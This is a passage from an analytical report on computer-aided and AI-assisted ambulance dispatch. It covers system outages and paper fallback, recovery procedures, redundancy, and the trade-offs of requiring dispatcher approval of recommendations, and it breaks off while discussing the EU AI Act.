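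Staff switched to paper forms and a card index that held the same questions as the software. They had trained for this, but the paper system couldn't keep up. Neighbouring ambulance services were busy too and could offer little help, so the London service automatically redirected calls to other emergency services, which answered 494 of them. Staff concentrated on finding the sickest patients and referred some of the others to a telephone advice line. Staff restarted CAD within 90 minutes but needed another four hours to return to normal, and call-takers worked on paper for about six hours in total.

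The review found one death in which the outage and the number of calls might have delayed treatment. The patient was conscious and breathing at first, and no ambulance was immediately free. When the patient got worse, the call-taker raised the priority, and an ambulance arrived 12 minutes later, but the patient had died. An inquest was still to come, and the review didn't judge whether the delay had made a difference. It found no other significant harm.

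The service emptied and disabled the recycle bin, appointed a chief information officer, and retrained staff to work on paper. The review also recommended maintenance several times a year, closer monitoring of the system's resources, and planned shutdowns of CAD before events such as New Year's Eve.

In April 2017 London Ambulance Service took CAD down overnight to install updates. The updates failed, and staff stayed on paper until 13:30 the next day. The service reports no measurable delay in answering calls or sending ambulances during that period. The backup method was essentially the same as in January, so the number of calls explains much of the difference. A drill on a quiet night therefore can't show how paper would perform on the busiest night of the year. If seven calls arrive each minute and the room can process five on paper, the backlog grows by 120 calls an hour.

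### Down quickly, up slowly

As in the trial stages, each dispatcher can hide the tool at her own desk, and the duty supervisor can switch it off for everyone. The software should also drop automatically from level 1 to level 2 or 3 when a check fails. A false alarm does little harm. In a control room with 20 incidents an hour, half an hour at level 2 means dispatchers handle ten incidents without advice on live traffic and cover. Staying at level 1 with bad data could lead a dispatcher to send an ambulance from the wrong side of the river.

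Moving to paper slows every call and leaves hours of typing afterwards, so one slow screen isn't reason enough to do it. The service should decide in advance how long a delay justifies the switch, and give the supervisor authority to order it without waiting for a diagnosis. Pseftis argues in *When a cyberattack becomes a public safety incident* that a police chief may have to start manual operations before anyone knows whether the cause is ransomware, broken equipment or a supplier's outage.

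The software should return to the higher level more slowly than it left, partly because a faulty feed often recovers and fails again. Suppose traffic data drop out for two minutes in every ten. Software that switched back at once would change level 12 times an hour, and the ranking could change each time. If it waited for 30 minutes of good data, it would drop once and stay at the lower level while the dropouts continued.

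Going back to CAD too soon after it has an outage is also dangerous, because it may fail again. In Victoria, Australia, an emergency call centre lost power at around 12:30 a.m. on 15 October 2025. *Power outage takes out Victoria's Triple Zero dispatch software* (Davis, 2025) reports that the power was off for 90 minutes, but CAD wasn't fully back until 4 a.m. because staff had to restore it in a way that would keep it working. Staff took notes with pen and paper for several hours.

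That day the state's emergency services minister told the Parliament of Victoria that nobody had reported any unanswered calls or adverse outcomes to her "at this stage" (*Emergency communication services*, 2025). An opposition member objected that she hadn't addressed delays in dispatch. *Resilience of the Triple Zero service*, from the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, notes reports that working on paper during recent outages had delayed dispatch, and announces an audit for 2026–27. According to AAP's *Outage forces triple zero operators to go pen and paper*, the state had already ordered a new CAD system, but the ambulance union didn't expect it until 2027.

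### Getting the paper back into CAD

When CAD restarts, its records are out of date. It may show ambulance A as free at its station when the crew left half an hour ago on a job that exists only on paper. If the tool restarts at that moment, it will recommend A. A safe return might take six steps:

1. The supervisor announces a changeover time. Call-takers enter every later call in CAD and stop starting new paper forms.
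2. Staff type in the forms for incidents that are still open, most urgent first, using the original times and marking each record as a late entry.
3. A dispatcher calls every crew by radio and asks where they are, what they are doing and the number of their incident.
4. A second person compares the answers with CAD, looking for forms without a record, two records of one incident, and units that CAD shows in the wrong place.
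5. Technical staff check that messages delayed during the outage haven't overwritten newer data.
6. The tool restarts last. It runs silently until its view of the fleet matches the radio roll-call, and only then does the supervisor turn its advice back on.

Staff can enter the closed incidents later, when the room is quiet. The service should leave the period out of the tool's training data, because times copied from handwritten forms are often approximate.

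Typing the forms into CAD can take hours. London would have received about 625 calls in the 90 minutes before CAD was available again, based on a rate of 2,500 in six hours. If each form takes two minutes to enter, that is about 21 hours of work, or two hours for ten people, while new calls continue to arrive. The real number of forms was probably lower, because some callers ring twice and other services took some of the calls.

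London's review recommended small changes that make this easier. Each form now has a unique number, which crews also write on their own patient record so staff can match the two. Laminated cards list the boxes staff must fill in, and managers check forms for gaps during the outage rather than afterwards. The review also recommended a full checklist of data files and settings before CAD returns to service. During a 2023 ransomware attack, Dallas checked about 1,900 police and fire devices before reconnecting them, as Pseftis describes.

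### Requests that never arrived in Baltimore

Dispatchers can fall back only if somebody notices the failure. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Report Concerning the Police-Involved Death in Baltimore City on June 24, 2025* (2026) describes how requests for help were lost between two control rooms. Police officers had restrained Dontae Melton, a 31-year-old man who appeared to be in a mental health crisis, and at 21:48 they asked their dispatchers for an ambulance. Dispatch told them that it had sent the request. The officers asked five times in all, and Melton became unresponsive while they waited. After almost 40 minutes, they drove him to a hospital, where he died.

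The fire department, which runs the city's ambulances, had received none of the requests, because of what the report calls an extended malfunction of CAD. One officer had suggested asking at the nearest fire station when an ambulance would come. That might well have exposed the fault, but his sergeant refused.

The medical examiner attributed the death to a combination of drug intoxication, overheating and restraint. The investigation could consider only whether police officers had committed a crime, so it didn't assess the dispatchers or establish whether an ambulance would have saved Melton. His mother blames the failure for his death. EMS1 reported soon afterwards that the full extent of the outage was unclear, so nobody outside the city can say how long staff should have been working by hand.

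According to CBS News' *A mom says failures in Baltimore's 911 system*, the city has secured about $12 million to replace its 20-year-old computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system, which will probably take several years. The current system broke down several times in 2025, but the city's chief information officer said at a hearing that it hadn't failed in 2026.

A new CAD would still need to confirm that messages arrive. The screen should show a request as sent only once the other control room's system has acknowledged it, and the dispatcher should telephone if no acknowledgement comes within, say, 30 seconds. New Zealand made a change of this kind after a house fire in Auckland killed two men in May 2024. RNZ's *Broken emergency comms led to delay in ambulance dispatch* (2024) reports that the fire service's call-takers sent an alert to the separate ambulance system, where a glitch delayed the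 response. Otago Daily Times' *111 call went missing during fatal fire* reports that the services added an on-screen error message about a week later.

### What 99.9% availability allows

A system that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. London's CAD was down for about that long in 2014, when the five unplanned outages listed in the review added up to 8 hours and 51 minutes. With that much downtime, a control room that handles 500 incidents a day would handle about 180 a year without CAD, if outages came at random times.

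Heavy use and bad weather cause some outages, so their timing isn't random. Heat may have brought down Baltimore's CAD. London's failed for 90 minutes on New Year's Day under more than three times its usual load. That was less than 0.02% of the year, so it would barely have changed an annual availability figure. A contract should therefore set a separate downtime limit for the busiest hours. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department had luckier timing. CBS News' *911 LA County Sheriff's Department system restored after overnight outage* reports that the department patched its CAD, then nearly 40 years old, just before the Palisades and Eaton wildfires, and that it crashed about a month later.

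Full recommendations will be unavailable more often than CAD because they need the tool and all five feeds to be working. If each of the six is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all six are up 0.999⁶ = 99.4% of the time, which leaves about 52 hours a year without full recommendations. The tool in the Copenhagen trial processed only three quarters of the calls.

ISE Magazine's *Burnout, Cyber Vulnerability, and Outdated Technology Threaten Emergency Service Readiness* (2025) reports a survey in which 88% of emergency communications centres had a technology outage in the past year, up from 75% the year before. Carbyne, which sells 911 technology, ran the survey with NENA, the association for 911 professionals. The figure covers all technology outages, so the share of centres that lost CAD is probably lower.

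### Backups that fail with the original

A second copy of the system nearly eliminates outages only if the two copies fail independently. If each is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and their failures are independent, both are down at once one millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. But if one in ten failures comes from something they share, such as a power supply, both are down for about 53 minutes a year, a hundred times as long.

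In August 2024, an IT contractor in Washington, DC, meant to change a few test devices but changed every device, which brought down CAD. FOX 5 DC's *DC addresses problems with 911 call center response following outage* reports that call-takers then wrote each call on a four-part form, and runners carried the copies to the police, fire and ambulance dispatchers. Because paper forms don't depend on software, they would still have worked if the same change had also disabled spare computers.

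The switch to the backup can fail too. In London in 1992, nobody had tested the changeover to the second server. In July 2026, New Zealand's civil defence website crashed during a tsunami alert because of a firewall problem, while a global outage had disabled the software that should have moved visitors to the backup site. 1News' *Civil Defence website crash during tsunami alert due to third-party problems* (2026) reports that officials had tested the site extensively over the previous year and have since added a manual way to switch. This was a public warning site, not a dispatch system, but a control room whose backup depends on one company's switching software has the same weakness.

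A recommendation tool and its fallbacks often share data. A second tool from another supplier will repeat the first one's mistakes about vehicle positions if both use the same AVL feed. If the tool's map still shows a demolished bridge, travel-time tables calculated from that map will repeat the tool's mistake at level 2. The printed response plan is less exposed to such errors, unless staff generated it from the same map.

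The service can look for these links by listing everything each level needs, including electricity and network cables, and then crossing out one item at a time. If crossing out one mobile network removes vehicle positions, crews' data terminals and the supervisors' phones, dispatchers need a radio that doesn't use that network. Ransomware disabled CAD and police records in Curry County, Oregon, in 2023, but the 911 centre could still take calls and speak to crews by radio.

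Standards for emergency communications centres apply the same principle to phone lines, power and alerts. The 2013 edition of the US National Fire Protection Association's standard NFPA 1221 required a primary and a secondary means of alerting each fire station. Security Sales & Integration's *How Well Do You Know NFPA 1221?* explains that 911 calls must be able to reach the centre by at least two paths on different routes. NFPA 1225, which replaced NFPA 1221, has a chapter on CAD, and its contents list on Standards.ie includes sections on a secondary dispatch method, backup and redundancy. Illinois General Assembly's *Title 83* requires at least four hours of backup power, tested monthly, which would outlast a 90-minute cut like Victoria's if the backup starts. Managers can write their own plans using guidance from NENA and the Nebraska Public Service Commission's *Public Safety Answering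 Point Continuity of Operations Planning Education Guide* (2021).

### Whether dispatchers can still do it unaided

A dispatcher working without the tool has to remember where crews are, judge how long drives will take, and keep some cover for the next call. A dispatcher who has accepted ranked lists for five years may have lost some of these skills, and a recruit who joined after the tool was introduced may never have learned them. Reliance on software began before machine learning. *Backup 911 Dispatch Center needs for the City of San Diego* observes that the choice of units and routes has become increasingly dependent on CAD.

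No published study seems to measure whether dispatchers lose skill after using recommendations. Cottrell and Hsiung argue in *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave* that AI tools make training more important, but this is opinion rather than measurement. The Swedish trial might allow a partial test. A computer withheld advice at random for 46 months, so researchers could check whether unaided choices got worse over that time. However, dispatchers used the tool in fewer than 2,000 situations, which may be too few to reduce anyone's skill. A tool that ranked units for every incident would affect skill much more.

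A service can collect its own evidence by having each dispatcher work one shift a month without the tool. It can then compare those shifts with the silent run on how long the dispatcher takes to decide and how often she misses a clearly closer unit. If the service already keeps tool-free shifts for testing new versions, it can use those instead of adding more. If performance falls, it could schedule the shifts more often.

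Drills without CAD disrupt more of the room, so services hold fewer of them. The 2013 NFPA standard required training on the centre's emergency plan at least once a year. London's review called the service's existing target of five maintenance shutdowns a year generally unsustainable. It recommended an average of at least two and a half, enough for each of the five shifts to work on paper once every two years. In the same document, the service planned to put every shift through an exercise during 2017.

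Two years is a long gap between drills, because if newcomers replace a fifth of the staff each year, about 36% of them will have joined since the last drill by the time of the next. Annual drills reduce that to 20%, and new staff can practise on paper during their initial training. London held three planned shutdowns in 2014 and two in 2015, but the review lists none for 2016, the year before the New Year's Day failure. Two unplanned outages in 2016 would still have given some of the staff practice.

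Drills should include the parts people tend to skip, such as the radio roll-call and typing the paper forms back into the computer. Trainers can imitate a busy night without endangering callers by adding invented calls to a simulated exercise until the paper system falls behind. The supervisor then learns roughly how many calls an hour staff can handle on paper and when to ask neighbouring services for help.

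## Arguments for and against requiring human approval

Most of the precautions so far are designed for systems in which a dispatcher approves every recommendation before a unit moves. English ambulance services dropped that requirement years ago for their most urgent calls. Their software applies a fixed rule, usually to send the nearest suitable ambulance, and doesn't learn from past incidents. Still, its use shows that a service can choose whether to require approval, and can estimate the benefits and drawbacks of doing so.

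### Services that already dispatch automatically

NHS England's *Operational productivity and performance NHS Ambulance Trusts* (2019) reports that an English service first used automatic dispatch in 2006, and that within 12 years every ambulance trust used it for the highest-priority calls. The review credits the software with faster responses and fewer wasted journeys at some trusts, but gives no figures.

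South East Coast Ambulance Service covers Kent, Surrey and Sussex. Under its *Dispatch Standard Operating Procedure* (2026), the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system automatically allocates units to Category 1 calls, which are immediately life-threatening, and dispatchers then review and amend its choices. For other calls, dispatchers choose units using CAD's suggestions and the map. NHS England's *Call Triage and Dispatch* (2024), a specification for suppliers, also specifies automatic dispatch of the nearest ambulance to Category 2 calls, which include many strokes and chest pains, but it doesn't show that any service works this way.

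The clearest figures come from CONFIRE, which dispatches fire engines and ambulances in California. On 7 June 2021, it began sending units automatically to its two most serious classes of medical call, Delta and Echo. In a draft evaluation ten weeks later, CONFIRE (2021) measured the time from a call entering the dispatch queue to the first unit receiving it, and compared it with the previous 12 months.

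| Class of call, from least to most serious | Dispatch after 7 June | Before (seconds) | After (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | By a dispatcher | 31 | 33 |
| Bravo | By a dispatcher | 27 | 28 |
| Charlie | By a dispatcher | 27 | 26 |
| Delta | Automatic | 28 | 10 |
| Echo | Automatic | 24 | 9 |

The other three classes barely changed, so automatic dispatch probably caused the drop of 15 to 18 seconds. The draft contains at least one error, since its average of 46 seconds for all medical calls is higher than the figure for any class. It also leaves out calls that took more than five minutes to process. More importantly, CONFIRE measured how soon a unit received the call, but didn't check whether it was the right unit or when it arrived.

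A similar saving may not show up in England's official response times. The clock for a Category 1 call can start as soon as CAD allocates a unit. If CAD does this 10 seconds into the call, where a dispatcher would have taken 25, the ambulance may arrive 15 seconds earlier, but the clock also starts 15 seconds earlier, so the official figure stays the same. To find out how much time approval adds, a service should measure from when the caller gets through.

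### The case for approval

Dispatchers hear things that aren't in any data feed. Wilson and colleagues found that the two staff on duty in the Welsh critical care hub spoke mostly to each other, and that much of this talk consisted of updates nobody had requested. A service can't easily turn such updates into data, because it doesn't know in advance which facts will matter. SECAmb expects its dispatchers to call crews at hospital to ask whether they are nearly finished, and to consider asking a crew how long a drive will take in bad weather. If a crew is assigned to a relative or friend, the control room has to send a second crew as though nobody had been assigned, because the first crew's judgement may suffer. A colleague may know about the relationship, which probably isn't recorded in CAD.

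Software can also repeat one mistake across many incidents. Kenneth Adams died in Dorset in October 2021 after an injury that kept bleeding. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Kenneth Adams Prevention of future deaths report* (2023) records that the algorithm used to assess his calls did not account for the persistent bleeding or his blood-thinning medicine. The coroner found that he would have survived if treated by 10:25, but the first ambulance arrived at 11:56. A law firm's article, Browne Jacobson's *Reports to prevent future deaths issues affecting ambulance trusts nationally*, notes that coroners identified the same omission after more than one death.

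That algorithm assessed patients and didn't choose units, but a faulty rule for ranking ambulances would spread in the same way. If the tool's map wrongly shows a bridge as open, every dispatcher gets the same bad advice on every shift, whereas if only one dispatcher makes that mistake, her colleagues can still send ambulances by another road.

Redirecting a wrongly sent unit also takes time. If a crew drive away from the patient for two minutes before the control room turns them round, they reach the patient four minutes later than if they had set off in the right direction. Sending a different ambulance may be faster, but sometimes none is available. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Kevin Woods*, another coroner's report, describes a night in Cornwall when 33 incidents were waiting for an ambulance at about 23:00. Every ambulance was already committed to a patient or held up at a hospital.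 When no ambulance is free, one wasted journey can delay several patients.

Finally, approval gives a named person responsibility for the decision. SECAmb states that staff who dispatch units act with the chief executive's authority, and it has team leaders review every Category 1 call. SECAmb's *Dispatch Audit Policy & Procedure* (2024) sets out how the service audits staff who manage units in CAD, and includes a form for those staff to reflect on the result. If a family asks why a nearer ambulance didn't come, the dispatcher can explain what she knew, and her manager can judge whether her decision was reasonable. With automatic dispatch, the service may be able to reproduce the ranking, but someone other than a dispatcher has to justify the decision to the family.

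### The case against approval

Approval takes time in every incident, including the great majority in which the recommendation is good. In the survival model used earlier, the 15 seconds that CONFIRE saved on Echo calls would raise a cardiac arrest patient's chance of survival by about 1.7 percentage points.

The delay also grows steeply when the room is busy. Suppose one dispatcher needs 30 seconds per incident on average, and incidents arrive at random and vary widely in how long they take. With 60 incidents an hour, she is busy half the time, and each incident waits 30 seconds on average before she turns to it. With 108 an hour, she is busy 90% of the time, and the average wait is four and a half minutes. She can take the most urgent calls first, but then the other patients wait longer. Hiring more dispatchers would help, but Jamison cites an estimate that more than 30% of dispatcher posts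 in the United States are vacant.

Requiring human approval can delay an ambulance. Patient Safety Learning's *New triage policy implicated in 44 year old’s death* describes a patient in the West Midlands, Ms Finch, who waited ten hours for an understaffed clinical team to assess her call and approve an ambulance. The coroner heard that the assessments had no time limit and no system of priorities. The clinicians were deciding whether she needed an ambulance at all, which takes longer than choosing between two ambulances, but a recommendation about which unit to send could also wait if nobody were free to approve it.

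People also reject good advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining people and AI tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. In the Swedish trial, published in 2026, dispatchers with advice also chose better than those without it but worse than the tool would have done alone. Nobody has established whether dispatchers or software are better at choosing units, so these studies can't show whether combining the two would help or hurt those choices.

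People may also approve recommendations without checking them when they are busy (see the earlier discussion of automation bias). In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that required a person to oversee an algorithm and concluded that people can't reliably perform the oversight expected of them. He argues that the policies also do harm by making faulty software look acceptable and shifting responsibility away from the agencies and suppliers that chose it. He proposes that agencies show, before using an algorithm, that its use is justified and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. A dispatch service that followed this advice would have to measure how many bad recommendations its dispatchers catch before counting their approval as a safeguard.

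### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame an operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and in Elish's analogy the operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. This could easily happen to a dispatcher. If she has three seconds to approve an ambulance and her map shows the same wrong position that the tool used, she can't reasonably detect the error, but the log will record that she sent the ambulance.

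Investigators don't always blame the operator. East of England Ambulance Service's *Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System* describes a complaint in which the fault lay with the software for assessing callers, not with the call-taker. The ombudsman raised the fault with the organisation that maintains the software, which promised to correct it in the next worldwide update. But it took an outside investigation to clear the call-taker, and many errors never receive one.

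A person can also be present without being able to change the outcome. A coroner's report reproduced by InquestIQ describes the death of a Mr Tyler in February 2024. He was alone, and the wait for an ambulance was five to seven hours. The coroner found that the call-takers had followed the algorithm correctly, although any clinician would have recognised that he was getting worse and having a cardiac event. The case supports both sides, because having people on the line didn't help him, but someone with clinical training and the freedom to raise his priority might have.

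### Rescued and spoiled recommendations

A simple model shows how these arguments trade off. Suppose the tool makes a bad recommendation in a share *e* of incidents. The dispatcher catches a share *c* of the bad ones and sends a suitable unit instead. She also replaces a share *w* of the good ones with something worse. Approval then rescues *e* × *c* of all incidents and spoils (1 − *e*) × *w*, so it lowers the error rate only if

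*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Say she catches half of the bad recommendations (*c* = 50%) and spoils one good recommendation in 50 (*w* = 2%). For 1,000 incidents:

| Tool's error rate | Errors without approval | Rescued | Spoiled | Errors with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

If dispatchers correct half of a tool's wrong recommendations (*c* = 50%) and mistakenly override 2% of its right ones (*w* = 2%), the effect of requiring approval depends on the tool's error rate, *e*. At an error rate of 5%, approval corrects errors in 2.5% of incidents and introduces them in 1.9%, a small improvement. At 1%, it corrects errors in 0.5% and introduces them in about 2%, so the total number of errors more than doubles even though the dispatchers are just as skilled. The two effects balance when *e* = *w*/(*c* + *w*), or about 3.8%. As a tool improves,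 dispatchers have to override it more selectively for approval to remain useful, and *c* may also fall because they get used to good advice.

The Swedish figures allow a rough check against real decisions. The tool alone would have been wrong in 27.8% of situations, and dispatchers who could override it were wrong in 31.7%, so their overrides added 3.9 percentage points more errors than they removed. They overrode it in 19.1% of situations. Even if every override either corrected or introduced an error, they corrected errors in at most 7.6% of situations, or about 27% of the tool's errors. They also replaced at least 5% of its good choices with wrong ones. Both limits depend on the estimate by Spangler and colleagues of how the tool would have performed if dispatchers had always followed it, and dispatchers may well be better at judging vehicles and roads than patients.

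### Severity and delay

Counting errors treats a minute's delay and an hour's delay as equally bad. To include severity, let *R* be the average time saved when the dispatcher rescues a bad recommendation, *S* the average time lost when she spoils a good one, and *D* the time that approval adds to every incident. Approval then reduces the total waiting time if

*e* × *c* × *R* > (1 − *e*) × *w* × *S* + *D*

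A tool that errs in 1% of incidents makes ten errors in 1,000. In this example, dispatchers correct five of them but change 20 good recommendations for the worse. If each corrected error would have delayed help by ten minutes and each bad change delays it by one, approval saves 50 minutes and loses 20. The net saving of 30 minutes is 1.8 seconds per incident, so approval causes more delay than it prevents if it takes longer than that.

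Now suppose the errors that approval catches are much worse, each delaying help by an hour, for example because the tool picked a crew whose ambulance had broken down. Approval then saves 300 minutes and loses 20, so it remains worthwhile as long as it takes less than about 17 seconds per incident. If it takes five seconds, the delays add up to 83 minutes and patients wait 197 minutes less in total. Errors still rise from 10 to 25, but most of those 25 are small. A service that judged approval only by counting errors would abandon it and make its patients wait longer.

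Large errors are also easier to notice, so the dispatcher probably catches more than half of them. She can help by accepting the recommendation when the difference is small. If two ambulances are within 30 seconds of each other, the one she picks instead is about as likely to be worse as better, and she loses time making the change either way.

Requiring approval doesn't always delay help, and a delay matters more for some patients than for others. If the call-taker needs another minute to find out what is wrong, the dispatcher can check the recommendation during that minute without delaying anyone. A 15-second delay hardly matters for a sprained ankle, but it does for a cardiac arrest, so delay is most harmful in the incidents where a bad recommendation is also most dangerous. Whether approval is worth the delay in cardiac arrests depends on how often the tool makes serious errors in them,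 and a service may have too few such cases to know.

### Faults that come in clusters

In the model so far, each error is separate. Suppose a faulty map update leads to 200 bad recommendations, and a dispatcher has an even chance of catching each one. On average, one gets through before the first catch. A single bad recommendation may look like a coincidence, so suppose the supervisor switches the tool off after the third catch. By then, an average of three will have got through, compared with all 200 under automatic dispatch if nothing else stops the fault.

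A single fault that causes a cluster of errors can change whether approval adds or saves waiting time over a whole year. Consider a control room with 20,000 incidents a year, a tool that errs in 1% of them, and approval that takes five seconds per incident. If each error that dispatchers catch would have added ten minutes of waiting, and each correct recommendation they wrongly change adds one, approval adds about 1,060 minutes of waiting over the year. If a fault then causes 200 more errors and approval prevents 197 of them, that saves 1,970 minutes, so approval reduces waiting by about 900 minutes over the year.

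This calculation overstates the benefit of approval in two ways. Automatic monitoring might have detected the fault after 20 incidents without a dispatcher's approval, leaving the dispatcher much less to prevent. The fault may also affect the information she would use to catch it. Dispatchers can't correct wrong positions if they have nothing to compare them with, as in London in 1992. InquestIQ's *Darryl Johnson* describes a crew who went to the wrong address. The fire service forced entry and found nobody, and the control room closed the call. The coroner raised concerns about the address and map database behind CAD. A dispatcher who approved that ambulance from the address on her screen would probably have found nothing wrong. For a fault like this, *c* is close to zero in all 200 incidents.

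### Designs between approval and automatic dispatch

A service can send the first unit automatically and have a dispatcher confirm or change it afterwards. If the review takes 15 seconds, requiring approval first delays every unit by 15 seconds, while automatic dispatch with a later review delays only the patients whose first unit was wrong. The disadvantage is that the wrong crew may already be on the road and too far away to help someone else who needs them.

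SECAmb's rules for Category 1 calls keep that disadvantage small. The service sends the nearest emergency unit of any type, and immediately adds a two-person ambulance if the first unit isn't one. A cardiac arrest should get at least four people. The patient would therefore probably need the first unit anyway. The dispatcher also has to announce each Category 1 incident over the radio with the first unit's expected arrival time, so she can't easily ignore an allocation CAD has made. The service has switched off automatic allocation for its duty team leaders, who have other responsibilities.

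At SECAmb, a trained volunteer near a suspected cardiac arrest can accept an alert and set off without further action by the dispatcher. A coordinator monitors the alerts and stands volunteers down if the scene is unsafe or the patient isn't in cardiac arrest. *Advancements in Public First Responder Programs for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a research review, recommends that control rooms send volunteers because staff there can assess the danger. But it also reports that in Stockholm and Gothenburg, where volunteers got their alerts more than a minute after ambulance crews, alerting both together would have brought help about a minute sooner.

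Automatic dispatch with a later review suits calls where any nearby crew can help and the service can spare one. It is a poor choice for sending a helicopter or the last ambulance in a district, or for sending a crew to a scene where they might be attacked.

Another option is to delay the unit for a limited time while someone checks. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation Report on Dispatch on Disposition* (2016) describes a test that allowed more time to assess all but the most urgent callers before sending an ambulance. SECAmb's dispatchers now have up to 240 seconds from the start of such a call, unless the assessment finishes sooner. Faster dispatch isn't always better, since an ambulance sent before anyone knows what is wrong may be the wrong kind or unnecessary.

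In a related decision, clinicians at English trusts review Category 2 calls to see whether the patient really needs an ambulance, and trusts have differed on whether to send one before the review is finished. Patient Safety Learning's *National rollout for triage scheme which cut ambulance journeys* reports that the West Midlands began holding some ambulances back for up to 23 minutes during the review, while three other trusts sent ambulances as soon as they were available and reviewed the calls in the meantime. NHS England stated that the pilot had cut journeys by 4% with no adverse incidents. An absence of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, because staff may not connect a patient's later death with a short delay. A review of an earlier delay scheme, published by Medway Council, found no evidence of harm to patients but couldn't completely exclude it.

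Any delay while waiting for approval needs a time limit, and the service has to decide what happens when it expires. If CAD then sends the unit automatically, approval is no longer required, and the dispatcher can only veto the recommendation before time runs out. If the incident passes to a supervisor instead, a person still makes the decision, provided the supervisor isn't as busy as the dispatcher.

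A third design asks for approval only when the tool's confidence is low. Suppose that 80% of recommendations are high-confidence, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 20% are low-confidence, with an error rate of 7%. With the same dispatcher as before, the results are:

| Dispatcher checks | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% |
| Every recommendation | 2.9% |
| Only low-confidence recommendations | 1.5% |

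A dispatcher does best when she checks only the fifth of recommendations that are most likely to be wrong. In Sweden, a similar division would have produced nearly as many correct choices as always following the tool. But if a vehicle's reported position has frozen, the tool can make a wrong recommendation with high confidence, and it would then send the ambulance without approval. The service should also require approval for reasons that don't depend on the tool's confidence, such as an outdated vehicle position, an unusual incident, the last free unit in an area, or a choice far from what a nearest-unit rule would give.

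The dispatcher can also decide before seeing the advice. If she selects ambulance A and the tool also recommends A, CAD sends it at once. If the tool recommends B, the screen shows B with a reason, and she chooses between them. For the most urgent calls, CAD could send A immediately and show the recommendation of B while the crew are leaving. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs that made people think before relying on AI, including one that asked for their own decision first, made them less likely to accept wrong advice. However, people rated the most effective designs worst. The experiment did not involve dispatch, and no published trial seems to have tested this order in a control room.

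Having the dispatcher decide before she sees the AI's recommendation keeps her in practice and records what she would have done without the tool. But she still has to work out every choice herself, so the tool saves her no effort, and she may defend her first choice simply because she made it. This approach probably suits quiet periods and moderately urgent calls better than a night with 30 incidents waiting.

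### When approval is a real safeguard

Dispatchers need time to check each recommendation. If each check takes 15 seconds and the room receives 60 incidents an hour, checking takes 15 minutes of staff time every hour. The service should measure how long approvals take in its busiest hours. If most take two seconds, dispatchers probably aren't checking properly, and the service should add staff or require approval for fewer recommendations, for instance by using the nearest-unit rule when the options are nearly tied.

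The dispatcher also needs information that the tool doesn't have. She can get it by talking to the crew over the radio, but not from a second screen that uses the same automatic vehicle location (AVL) feed. Trainers can test this in a simulation by showing an ambulance in the wrong place and seeing whether anyone notices. If nobody does, approval doesn't protect against that fault.

A dispatcher's authority has to match her responsibility. She should be able to reject a recommendation without asking permission. SECAmb lets its dispatchers delay assigning a crew when they expect a better option, as long as they record why. It also requires operational team leaders who overrule a dispatcher to record their reason, so dispatchers aren't the only ones who have to explain their decisions. Managers and suppliers should answer for errors that the dispatcher could not have detected.

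Finally, the dispatcher needs practice at choosing units unaided, or she will have no judgement of her own to compare with the tool's. The Swedish trial is slightly reassuring. Spangler and colleagues checked whether choices made without advice changed during the trial, mainly to see whether dispatchers had learned from the tool, and found no sign that the choices got better or worse. But those dispatchers probably used the tool too rarely to lose any skill.

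A dispatcher without the time, information, authority and practice to check recommendations catches few bad ones, but callers still wait for her approval and the log still records that she gave it. In that case, the service might do better to send the nearest ambulance to a cardiac arrest automatically when several are nearby, and review the decision afterwards. It should not use the tool for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as sending the only free ambulance out of a district, until a dispatcher can check its advice properly.

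## Legal duties and public accountability

In some places the law requires people to be able to oversee software like this, so a service can't decide whether dispatchers must approve recommendations only by weighing delay against errors. The European Union has the most specific rules. In the United States and the United Kingdom, most of the law that binds a control room covers broader subjects, such as medical records or discrimination.

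### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Point 5(d) covers AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, fire or medical services, to set priorities for dispatching them, or to triage emergency patients. This includes both software that judges how ill a patient with chest pain is and software that chooses which ambulance to send.

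A tool that only recommends probably counts too. The annex refers to systems "used to dispatch", and a dispatcher who works from a ranked list is using it to dispatch. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. The exemption is for narrow jobs, such as a preparatory task or a check on work that a person has already finished. A supplier would have a weak argument that ranking ambulances only prepares the dispatcher's decision, because a ranking is meant to influence the choice, as advice about patients seems to have done in the Swedish trial. A tool that reviews past dispatches for oddities has a much stronger claim to the exemption. Route guidance is a less clear case, since the crew use it after the dispatcher has chosen them.

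Under Recital 12, the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. If an EU service copied the English practice of automatically sending the nearest suitable ambulance, the Act would probably not cover its software, even though it would cover a learned tool that can only give advice.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. The new date for systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

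Under Article 111 of the original Act, the duties apply to a system already in use before the start date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus moved the cut-off to match the new start date and kept the 2030 deadline. A service relying on this should check the final wording and ask its lawyers whether a planned update counts as a significant change. Switching from sending the nearest unit to protecting cover is more likely to count than updating the map.

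| Subject | What the Act requires | What it could mean in a control room |
|---|---|---|
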